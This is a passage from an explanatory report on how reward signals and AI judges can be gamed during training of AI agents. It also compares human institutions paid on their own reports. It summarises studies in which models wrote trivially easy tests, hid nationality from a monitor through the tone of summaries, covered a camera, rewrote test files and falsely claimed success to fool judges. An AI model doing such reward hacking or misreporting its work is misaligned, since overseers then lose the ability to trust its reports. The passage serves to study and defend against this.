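| 6 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0 |

In the first three rounds, the design estimate nearly triples although the agent has learned nothing about whether its programs work. If no outcome ever arrived, all three estimates would settle at 0.8, but only because two of them copy the third. Their agreement would not be evidence that 0.8 is accurate, since they would also agree at 0.1 if the third estimate were 0.1.

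The real outcomes start to arrive in round 4, and the report estimate drops at once. The design estimate keeps rising for two more rounds because it is still catching up with the earlier, inflated estimates for the later stages. In a project with ten stages, the estimate for the first stage would not reflect the bad outcomes until nine rounds after the estimate for the last stage did.

Once the agent acts on its estimates, the error can reinforce itself as well as spread. Suppose two designs are each worth 0.5, but the agent values one at 0.4 and the other at 0.6. If it picks the design with the higher estimate, it picks the overrated one, and training then copies the 0.6 back to earlier stages. Real outcomes would eventually bring the estimate down to 0.5, but without them the agent keeps preferring whatever it has overrated.

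Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm from the start of the report, avoids the problem by comparing final scores instead of using value estimates. But it needs a final score for every attempt, so training still has to wait for the outcomes.

### A slow check behind a fast one

Learning from quick signals eventually has to be checked against the real outcome. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes a common arrangement in which a fast inner loop learns from quick signals that may be wrong, and a slow outer loop discards whatever does badly by the real outcome. For example, a company can make decisions based on its number of daily users, but it will go bankrupt if those users never bring in a profit.

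The outer loop provides too little information to be enough on its own. Gwern imagines running a business where the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, so a single yes or no has to guide billions of decisions. A simple method of learning the video game Pong has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent plays 100 games of 200 decisions each and wins 12. Training encourages all 2,400 decisions in the games it won and discourages the other 17,600, including every good shot in the games it lost. Over enough games, training favors the good shots, but one such agent needed roughly 200,000 games to become slightly better than its computer opponent. Developers who get results only once a year, in December, can't average over nearly that many.

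Researchers at DeepMind combined the two loops to train agents to play capture the flag in teams. Within each match, the agents learned from points for events such as taking a flag. These points came often, but earning them didn't always help the team win. After each set of matches, the researchers replaced losing agents with altered copies of winning ones. The alterations included changes to how much an agent valued each kind of point. Winning therefore determined which of these values were kept, although the agents didn't learn from it directly.

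The developers of the repair agent could do something similar by training several versions in June, each with a different quick reward, and recording all of each version's work. In January they would drop the versions whose code lost the most orders, along with the rewards used to train them. This should work better for models than for companies. Gwern points out that a successful company can't copy itself, so its good habits tend to fade or die with it, whereas anyone with the files can copy a model exactly.

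The main problem is what goes wrong before the outcome arrives. A large firm such as Sears can take decades to fail. The heart-drug trial, also an outer loop, gave the right answer only after the drugs had become common treatment. A slow check can't protect against a first mistake that nobody can undo. The outer signal also has to be the true outcome. Gwern describes bankruptcy as a test that a company can't cheat, which is fair if the aim is to make money. If the aim is to serve customers well, profit is another proxy, and a company that misleads its customers may pass the test for a long time. The essay also notes that human experts seldom become reliable without timely feedback.

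### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take nearly the opposite approach and keep later results out of the reward. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

immediate reward + expected later rewards.

Under MONA it learns to maximize

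immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

where the approval is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer, who can be a person or a model, makes that judgment without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still follow a long plan, but training teaches it only the steps that looked sensible to the overseer when it took them.

MONA is meant to prevent reward hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward that the agent hasn't earned. Researchers at Google DeepMind built three tasks where this could happen. In the first, a language model had to write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. For example, if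 every test for a prime-number checker uses a number that isn't prime, a function that always answers "no" will pass them all. The model's reward rose, but its code did badly on a proper set of hidden tests. With MONA, the reward was lower and the code was better. Both methods used the same scores, and the only difference was that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the reward for passing the tests, while MONA didn't.

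In the second task, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's finances did so only 70 percent of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It wrote a favorable summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English," the new summary included a warning about "very little disposable income." The monitor detected almost nothing. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

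The third task was a grid game where an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected the block. An ordinary agent with enough foresight used one block to cover the camera and then scored twice, but the MONA agent didn't. The researchers also made the approval less accurate by adding random errors. The MONA agent then had to look further ahead for itself to solve the task at all, but even with large errors there was a range of foresight where it solved the task without covering the camera.

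An agent trained with MONA learns only what its overseer can appreciate, so it will miss good strategies that the overseer can't. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Training on approval would probably never have produced it. The researchers don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still catch and fix those systems' mistakes.

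The other drawback matters more here, because MONA doesn't stop a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still have written code that recognized each test and returned the stored answer. The repair agent's false "fixed and tested" message is also a single step, and if the overseer believes it, the agent gets the overseer's approval. MONA would help only if the agent learned to prepare for the false message, for example by deleting its logs early on so that nobody could check the message later.

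### Foresight or hindsight?

*RLHS* and *MONA* give conflicting advice. *RLHS* attributes the problem to the rater's forecast, which the assistant could inflate, and replaces that forecast with consequences. *MONA* attributes the problem to the consequences and discusses *RLHS* as an example of what to avoid. Farquhar and colleagues tested a related idea on the loan task. They let a frozen copy of a model finish the task and based the approval on its decision instead of the overseer's judgment. The smuggling returned because the agent learned to write a gloomy or cheerful summary, and the frozen model responded to that tone.

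A very accurate forecast could do the same damage. If the overseer asked a prediction market which summaries would lead to a high score, traders might spot the nationality hidden in some summaries and bet on those, and the overseer would unknowingly approve the trick. MONA protects the agent's training by basing approval on whether the overseer can see why a step is good, so it can miss steps that are good for reasons the overseer doesn't see.

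Whether to judge early or wait for the outcome probably depends on what the overseer can find out without relying on the agent, which would reconcile the two experiments. The customer in the shop had only the assistant's word to go on, so foresight was worthless. An overseer who held the product table could have rejected the false 8K claim without hindsight. In the loan task, the overseer could read the whole summary, and consequences added a new way to cheat. Similarly, an engineer who can read the shop's new code is in a good position to judge it in June, but the shop's owner, who has only the agent's description, would do better to wait for December.

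## What happens when another model does the judging?

A single round of training may produce hundreds of attempts, and an engineer can't read all the code the agent writes, so developers often have a judge model read it instead. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate apps and websites, presents judge models as an option for tasks too ambiguous for fixed rules. Nobody can write a test for whether a medical explanation is clear or a web page looks good, but a language model can give an opinion on either within seconds.

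*The Verification Horizon* compares verifiers by how easily they can score work in bulk, how much of the user's real aim they capture, and how well they withstand a model that is learning to raise its score. Software tests are easy to run in bulk and fairly hard to game, but they capture little of that aim. Human experts capture much of it and are hard to game, but they cost too much to use in bulk. Judge models are easy to run in bulk and capture much of the aim, but a model in training can learn to exploit them.

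### From a rubric to a score

A judge can give a single overall mark, but developers often supply a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for the particular question. The judge reads the question, the response and the criteria, and answers yes or no to each criterion. The score is

(weight of desired criteria met + weight of undesired criteria avoided) ÷ total weight.

Suppose someone asks what to do about a headache after a fall. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining when to seek emergency care, 3 for listing the warning signs, and 2 for not recommending a drug that could worsen bleeding. A response that earns only the 5 and the 2 gets 7 of 10 points, a score of 0.7. If the judge also accepts "watch for anything unusual" as a list of warning signs, the response scores 1.

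Model judges that use rubrics can look very reliable when their verdicts are averaged. When the Qwen Team used them to rank eight models on 671 web design tasks, the rankings correlated with people's at 0.81 to 0.91. But the judges agreed with people on only 34 to 41 percent of individual comparisons. Training rewards individual responses, so this agreement rate is probably the better guide to how well such a judge would work as a reward.

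### A cheap judge and a stronger panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far a rubric score can drift. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with a single judge model providing the rewards. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and now old, in some runs and the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same responses.

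Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
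| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end, most of what the model was learning from GPT-4o-mini was how to get credit it hadn't earned. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing after the panel's had leveled off, so the model was still finding new ways to get unearned credit, and the share of such credit didn't rise simply because real improvements had run out. On HealthBench, an outside set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training stopped.

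The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the response supplied only some of the things a criterion asked for. In the second, the judge credited a point that the response implied but never made. In the third, the judge accepted something on the right topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Adding a second judge may therefore do little to correct the first, since the two may miss the same things. The panel may miss them too, in which case the table understates the problem.

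Calling three frontier models for every criterion is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the trained model. They put the rubric in its prompt, collected its responses, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same responses without the rubric. The rubric makes less difference as the model learns to follow it unprompted. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score did not indicate when to stop training. Moya and colleagues' proof that training data cannot in general expose accepted errors still applies. The measure also assumes that a model that can see the rubric will honestly try to follow it.

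### When the rubric is the problem

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare responses from the medical model trained with the better judge with those from the original model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions. Without it, the panel preferred the original on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

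The rubrics may explain this. About 90 percent of their weight was for things a response should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent was for avoiding faults or getting facts right. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it can go wrong. The trained model wrote longer answers that made more claims, including more false ones. This fits the scoring, since an extra paragraph can earn points and will seldom lose any. But it is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't retrain the model with a more balanced rubric. No doctors compared the answers, either.

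### Confident endings and busy agents

A model judging an agent has to determine whether the agent achieved anything from a record of its messages and actions. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested this on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which a database shows whether the agent made the refund or booking. Five judge models read about 300 conversations under different instructions, such as using a checklist or going step by step.

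Advani measured the judges by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64, when it wasn't shown the agent's closing message. With the message, it scored 0.58. It scored only 0.63 even when given the full task specification, which the agent never had.

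Confident wording seems to cause much of the judges' error. Advani compared agents that falsely claimed success with agents that admitted failure. On average, the judges rated the false success as more complete in 70 to 82 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the instructions. Both agents had failed, so a perfect judge would have rated them equally. Training an agent with these scores as the reward would teach it to hide its failures.

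Advani also tested judges on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated personal apps through code and write no closing message. The judges seemed to treat a long, complicated series of actions as evidence of success. Advani unfairly counts the best AUROC, 0.54, as another failure. Every attempt in that comparison had failed, and the only difference was whether the agent admitted it, so a perfect judge of completion would get 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores of between 0.27 and 0.37 are more worrying, because they mean it usually rated the attempts with false claims as more complete.

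A simple classifier that counts words and phrases did much better on tau2-bench, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. It would probably make a poor reward, though, because training against it might just change the agent's vocabulary. Rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style flipped both its verdicts and the judges' in roughly 20 to 25 percent of cases.

Advani used the judges only as monitors, so the study doesn't show how quickly an agent would learn to exploit them. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that one agent learned during training to fill its actions with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the judge and led to false passes. Adding a style check stopped this. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that an agent could rerun the same test several times to look as if it were fixing and retrying. As a defense, it uses a program that checks for repeated or empty commands.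 The program can only subtract points, so fooling it earns the agent no extra points.

### A judge that did no harm

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model against a judge and found no measurable damage. They used authorization rules, which allow or deny a request based on ten facts about it, such as the tool and the user's role. The model had to explain each decision by citing the facts behind it. The ten facts have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can try them all and determine exactly which facts mattered.

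The true score combines precision, the share of cited facts that mattered, with recall, the share of the necessary facts that the explanation cited:

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

minus small penalties for long explanations and wrong decisions. The researchers damaged this exact verifier in seven ways. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters against each version for 150 steps while recording the true score, which started at 0.731.

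| Verifier used in training | True score at the end (one figure per run) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Language model reads which facts the explanation cites | 0.865 |
| One authorization rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Similar facts treated as the same | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random misreading of 15% of the facts | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.692 |
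| Checks only that the cited facts are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The last verifier in the table did the most harm because it always passes an explanation that cites everything. In one late example, the model cited eight facts when three settled the decision. If only those three mattered, its precision was 3/8 and its recall 1, for a true score of about 0.55, but the verifier would give it full marks. At the end of one run, this verifier gave an average score of 0.940 when the true average was 0.667. The verifier that checked only the decision failed because nearly every response got the decision right, so in 137 of the 150 steps the scores were equal and the model learned nothing.

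The language-model judge did as well as the exact verifier, which seems to contradict the rubric study, but its job was much easier. It only had to identify which facts an explanation cited, and a program checked whether they were the right ones. In the rubric study, GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a response had really made a medical point. The harmless result also comes from one judge in one short run, so it shows that a judge can be safe in a narrow role but provides little evidence about judges of open-ended work.

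### Errors that change the order

A verifier's scores can be far from the truth and still train a model well. The verifier with the missing rule ended up scoring responses 0.3 to 0.4 too low, yet the model trained on its scores did about as well as one trained on exact rewards. This makes sense because training compares responses with each other.

Suppose four answers deserve scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. A judge that takes 0.2 off every score leaves each answer as far above or below average as before, so training doesn't change. But if the judge scores the best three answers correctly and gives the worst one 0.8, the average becomes 0.725. Training now encourages the worst answer and discourages the one that deserves 0.7.

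Arunkumar and colleagues call the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two answers its selection error, with ties counting as half. It was 0.09 for the language-model judge and 0.50, no better than chance, for the verifier that checked only the decision. In the main set of runs, damage rose with selection error, and it rose more than twice as steeply for verifiers that were too generous. The model can learn to pursue the undeserved rewards that a generous verifier gives, while a harsh verifier mostly rejects good work. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and models, generous errors again did more damage, but the amounts differed.

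The model also has to produce the answers that a judge wrongly accepts before it can learn to exploit the error. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges that accept certain worthless answers to mathematics problems. For each type of worthless answer, they multiplied how often the untrained model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. With 256 answers per training step, a type that makes up 4 percent of answers and passes half the time earns about five rewards per step. A type that makes up 0.3 percent of answers earns fewer than one, even though it passes 90 percent of the time.

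In the main experiments, 12 runs ended in exploitation, and this product correctly identified the first type to take hold in all of them. The judge's error rate alone identified it in only six. The product also explains why the more accurate of two related judges did worse. That judge was right 97.9 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the other, but it was more likely to accept the particular answers the model produced. Models exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in one.

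Lyu and colleagues had to plant these answers by including them in earlier training. Without that, the answers were so rare that no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. Exploitation also appeared only on hard problems, where few honest answers succeed and an accepted fake therefore stands out from its group. The repair agent is at risk on both counts, because its false message does not have to be planted and has the fewest real successes to compete with on hard bugs.

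Ranking answers correctly isn't enough either. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that a reward's distance from the truth doesn't by itself determine its effect, and that some errors even help. In their simplest model, an answer is reinforced at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose an excellent answer is worth 1 and has a probability of 1 percent, a mediocre answer is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 30 percent, and everything else is worth −1. The average is −0.44. The excellent answer is reinforced at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 and the mediocre one at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as fast.

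With perfectly accurate rewards, the model can settle on the mediocre answer and stay there for a very long time. If a judge wrongly scores that answer at −1, it stops becoming more likely and the excellent one replaces it. The researchers saw something similar when they trained a model to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier, giving half marks for following only one could lead the model to learn just the easy one, while rewarding it only when it followed both could teach it both.

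This correction is useful but hard to apply. The researchers adjusted the usual accuracy test for reward models to ignore errors that should be harmless. The new scores were usually better at predicting how well training would go, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The theory gives more reason to worry about false success reports. A high score for a worthless answer can lead to reward hacking, and if the answer is common, even a middling score can slow learning.

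### Judges that share the agent's mistakes

A model can also act as its own judge. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) mentions rewards based on a model's own probabilities among the methods for tasks with no objective check. A related method rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and six answers are 42, three are 45 and one is something else. If 42 is right, rewarding it makes the model more reliable. If 45 is right, each correct answer scores 0.6 below average, and training gradually removes it. The reward measures only whether the model agrees with itself, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets the highest reward. In Gupta and Joshi's majority-vote example, the rewards became less accurate as they rose.

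A separate judge may still reward a model for claiming success. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that the Qwen Team trained to simulate computer environments by predicting what a real terminal, website or app would show after a given command. A judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and consistency. During training, the simulator began to insert phrases like "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. This raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

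The team took three steps to stop this. They used programs to check some of the predictions, although the judge's score still counted nine times as much. They told the judge to require an exact match wherever the output was predictable, so praise there earned nothing. They also showed the judge only the predicted output, not the simulator's reasoning. *Qwen-AgentWorld* doesn't give figures for how common the behavior was before or after these changes. The behavior matters more here than in a chatbot because the team uses the simulator to train other agents. If it had continued, those agents could have trained in a simulation that reported success when their actions had failed.

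OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how a rewarded quirk passed between models. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's responses. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to favor responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins over responses to the same tasks that didn't.

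OpenAI applied that reward only when the model was playing the nerdy character, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion when it wasn't. The company then found many mentions of goblins in the example responses it had used to train GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, the model mentions goblins more often, and some of those responses become training examples that make goblins even more common. GPT-5.5 never had the nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then.

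This is the company's own account, and the company didn't retrain a model without the reward to confirm the cause, though the evidence fits its explanation well. Mentions of goblins are unusually easy to investigate because anyone can search for the word. If a judge had rewarded unearned claims of success, those claims could have spread in the same way but would have been harder to find, because a search for "successfully" would also have returned the honest reports.

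### Adding examples of good work

Damani and colleagues propose training a second model, called a discriminator, to tell demonstrations of good work from the agent's own output. They multiply the ordinary reward by the discriminator's estimate of how likely a piece of work is to be a demonstration, so the work has to pass the check and also resemble the demonstrations. They keep training the discriminator alongside the agent.

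The researchers tested this on arithmetic puzzles that a model could appear to solve by rewriting the test file. Ordinary training pushed the hacking rate above 96 percent, even when they penalized the model for moving away from its starting point. With the discriminator, the rate was 1 percent, and the share of puzzles the model really solved rose from 20 to 60 percent. Another AI model wrote the demonstrations for this test, and 10 percent of them contained the hack.

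An ideal discriminator's estimate is

share of demonstrations ÷ (share of demonstrations + share of the agent's work),

where both shares refer to work of a particular kind. Suppose rewritten tests appear in 10 percent of the demonstrations and 90 percent of the agent's passing work. A hack then earns 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1, and an honest solution that passes earns 0.9. Honest attempts pay better as long as more than one in nine succeeds. This may be why hacking briefly increased around step 30 and then disappeared. Once it was common, it was easy to recognize as the agent's work.

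The researchers used human demonstrations of bug fixing and story writing. In bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50 to 65 percent while the edits stayed about as small as human ones, whereas ordinary training taught the model to rewrite whole programs. In story writing, a judge set the reward by comparing each story with a human one. Stories from ordinary training won slightly more of these comparisons, but more than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of human stories. The discriminator kept the tone much closer to the human range.

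This method can detect only differences that appear in the discriminator's input. A rewritten test file appears in the agent's work, but a false "fixed and tested" may match an honest engineer's message word for word. To detect the false claim, the discriminator would need more than the message, such as the commands that the agent ran.

### Judges that test the work and keep changing

The Qwen Team had a similar problem with web pages. Judges that saw only code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the model being trained wrote longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that plans a series of clicks, scrolls and key presses, runs them in a real browser, and scores the results. With this judge, code length stayed stable and the model did better on test problems. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* describes related judges that look for evidence in the live app instead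 of relying on the agent's record. These judges use information that doesn't come from the agent, which is also why hindsight was useful in the shop experiment.

The survey also describes a system that keeps retraining its reward model on the agent's latest work, but the survey still calls robustness under prolonged training an open problem. In *The Verification Horizon*, the best evidence for continually rebuilding the verifier comes from the software repair runs with a regularly updated monitor. Across three sets of test problems, the average share of problems the model solved with a shortcut fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, and the share it solved without one rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent.

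Those are large improvements, but the same monitor penalized shortcuts in training and identified them in the results. If the model had found a shortcut that the monitor didn't recognize, the team would have counted it as a clean solution.

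## What happens in human institutions that are paid on their own reports?

Organizations can also miss failures when they reward people for figures those people report themselves. Inquiries and historians have since reconstructed at least part of the real figures in three well-known cases: harvests in China, waiting times at American hospitals and test scores in Atlanta.

### Grain in the Great Leap Forward

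In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China quickly and merge its farms into communes. The government took part of each harvest to feed the cities and sell abroad, so it needed to know how much grain there was. Local officials reported their harvests up through each level of government to the provinces, which reported to Beijing.

Beijing had almost no way to check the reports it received. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, explain that the government had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not signal a shortage. The press printed only triumphs, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. The national statistics bureau depended on local bureaus, which took orders from local leaders. Its former director recalled advising provincial bureaus to report whatever pleased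 those leaders, but to keep the real numbers in case Beijing ever asked for them.

Mao promoted enthusiasts and removed doubters, so officials competed to announce record harvests. In July 1958 the highest claimed rice yield was roughly 25 metric tons per hectare. By early September, officials in Guangdong claimed about 450.

All 22 provinces in the data overstated their 1958 harvests. Officials in Shandong reported 50 million tons when the real figure was about 12 million. Jilin's reports were the most accurate, at 6 million tons instead of 5.3 million. Leaders in Beijing knew that the reports were exaggerated but not by how much. Even after allowing for exaggeration, the vice premier responsible for agriculture estimated in November that the national harvest was 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst. A later recalculation put it at 200 million.

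The Chinese government was so worried about a surplus that it cut the area sown with grain by almost 10 percent in 1959. It exported a record 4.2 million tons of grain that year, although the harvest fell by 15 percent. Estimates of the deaths in the famine range from about 15 million to at least 45 million. False reports were only one cause. In *China's Great Leap*, An, Li and Yang (2001) blame central planning more broadly, because the government moved resources from farms to industry and took so much grain that peasants were too hungry to work well.

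The truth reached China's leaders through visits to the countryside. In October 1960 Mao learned of mass deaths in Xinyang, a prefecture where at least a million people had died. He sent colleagues and even bodyguards to see conditions in the countryside. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home province in early 1961. That year China imported 5.8 million tons of grain, up from less than 0.1 million.

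Provincial officials seem to have known about the famine much earlier than Beijing. Fan and colleagues found that by 1959 these officials were returning more grain to villages in the provinces with the worst famine, whereas Beijing's transfers between provinces didn't favor those provinces until 1961. Leaders in Beijing could also have produced this pattern by knowing about the famine and refusing to change course, and a few reports of shortages did reach them in 1959. But if they had known how little grain there was, they would have had little reason to plant less of it.

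### Waiting times in Phoenix

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, set a target of seeing patients within 14 days and calculated waits from dates that its schedulers entered. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) describes how schedulers in Phoenix entered those dates.

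The recorded wait for a new patient began only when a scheduler created an appointment or added the patient to the official waiting list. Of 55 employees inspectors asked, 28 had instead handled paper printouts of requests, some of which sat in desks for weeks. For existing patients, the wait was supposed to start on the date the patient wanted. But 30 of 40 schedulers and supervisors based that date on when an appointment was available, which could make the recorded wait zero.

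The director of the Phoenix system claimed large improvements and received a 1.5 percent raise and an award of $8,495. The VA later withdrew both. Doctors' performance pay also depended partly on how soon they had appointments available. A Phoenix doctor wrote to a colleague, "Can I just say smoke and mirrors?" after a doctor at another VA hospital asked how Phoenix had cut its waits from 238 days to 7.

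The inspectors searched medical records for the earliest sign that each patient had wanted care. The VA Office of Inspector General's interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), includes some of their results.

| Measure | Reported | Inspectors' finding |
|---|---|---|
| New patients seen within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | 16% |
| Primary care patients seen within 7 days of the date they wanted, summer 2013 | 86% | 59% |
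| Average wait for a sample of 226 new patients | 24 days | 115 days |

These figures cover only patients who were eventually seen. More than 3,500 others were waiting without being on the official list.

Unlike Beijing, the VA had plenty of checks. Its regional office found that Phoenix was breaking the scheduling rules in 2012 and again in 2013, and the inspector general had published 18 reports on scheduling problems since 2005. But these findings led to little change. In May 2013 a senior official waived the rule that hospital directors must certify their compliance, after directors worried that inspectors might later prove them wrong.

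The main complainants were two Phoenix doctors, one of them retired. Their allegations led to a full investigation after a congressional hearing. One allegation was that 40 patients had died while waiting. The inspectors found 28 patients with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died, but could not establish that the delays had caused the deaths.

Some of the error could arise without dishonesty. Ten schedulers said they had learned to enter the next available date as the date the patient wanted, and only about half of the schedulers had finished the required training. One doctor explained that the share of new patients seen within 14 days had dropped from 50 to 35 percent because the clerks had become more efficient at booking people from the waiting list. When the clerks were slower, they filled only the nearest appointments, which made the figure look better.

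### Test scores in Atlanta

Teachers in Georgia's public schools give their students a state multiple-choice test every year, and the schools hold the answer sheets before returning them for scoring. The Governor's Special Investigators' *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, completed in 2011, found cheating on the 2009 test in 44 of the 56 schools it examined. It identified 178 educators as involved, 82 of whom confessed. Some pointed to the right answers during the test, and others met afterwards to replace wrong answers with correct ones.

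A school that met 70 percent of its targets earned bonuses of $50 to $2,000 for every employee. The investigators thought this money mattered much less than fear. The superintendent promised to replace principals who missed their targets for three years, and replaced 90 percent of all principals during her tenure.

The district had an office for internal investigations, but it was not independent. When one employee reported that teachers were pointing out answers, a senior official gave the employee blank forms to fill in without that detail. The same official later reprimanded the employee over another report of cheating.

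Downey (2015), in *State*, traces the state's inquiry to a newspaper investigation of improbable score gains. At Parks Middle School, for example, the share of eighth graders who met the mathematics standard had risen from 24 to 86 percent in a year. The state then used scanners to count answers changed from wrong to right, and flagged classes where the count was more than three standard deviations above the state average. At Parks, 89.5 percent of classes were flagged. A year later, with reporters watching the district and state observers in some schools, 4 percent of classes at Parks were flagged.

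The investigators point to a principal who, they found, had coordinated cheating at one school and then moved to another. The share of flagged classes fell from 40.7 to 5 percent at the old school, which now had state monitors, but rose from 3.9 to 19.4 percent at the new one, which had none. Some principals said that students had become afraid to erase. This is only one case, but such fear should have lowered the share at both schools.

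The district based each year's targets on the previous year's scores, so cheating one year raised the next year's target, and teachers had to cheat more to reach it. According to *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (Office of Governor Nathan Deal, 2011), thousands of children missed out on remedial teaching because their scores were too high to qualify.

These three cases are famous because they went so wrong, so they are weak evidence of how common such failures are. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for suspicious answer patterns across Chicago's public schools and estimated that serious cheating happened in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year. The rate responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

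### When to check, and when to pay less

Economists had studied parts of this problem for decades. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Michael Darby and Edi Karni, 1973) introduced the idea of credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them. For example, a patient can't tell from how they feel after surgery whether the appendix removed was healthy or diseased. Similarly, a buyer can't check the repair agent's claim that it ran a test if nobody kept a log.

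In Phoenix, by contrast, every veteran knew roughly how long the wait had been, just as Chinese villagers knew they were hungry. In Atlanta, a middle school principal noticed that new students' work didn't match their high scores. In all three cases some people knew the truth but had no say in the rewards. Checking may therefore be much easier than it looks if the people affected by the result can report it directly.

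When checking is expensive, a contract can limit it to certain reports. Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) considers an investor who must pay to find out how much a business has earned. If each report either always or never leads to a check, the best contract resembles an ordinary loan. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the investor inspects the books only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay it. A borrower who can pay then gains nothing by lying, and the investor avoids the cost of checking borrowers who pay in full.

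In Townsend's example the profitable lie is a report of failure, but in Atlanta it was a report of success. By the same reasoning, the district should have inspected the schools with the largest gains. Instead, it celebrated those schools and put principals and teachers with low scores on improvement plans. The theory also assumes that the investor acts on what a check reveals, which the VA repeatedly failed to do.

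Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) explains how rewards can do damage even when every report is true. Suppose a teacher divides the week's preparation time between test practice, which the school can measure, and writing, which it can't. Students need both, so let the value of the work be the hours spent on one times the hours spent on the other.

| Pay | Hours on test practice | Hours on writing | Value to students |
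|---|---|---|---|
| Flat salary | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Small bonus for test scores | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Large bonus for test scores | 11 | 1 | 11 |

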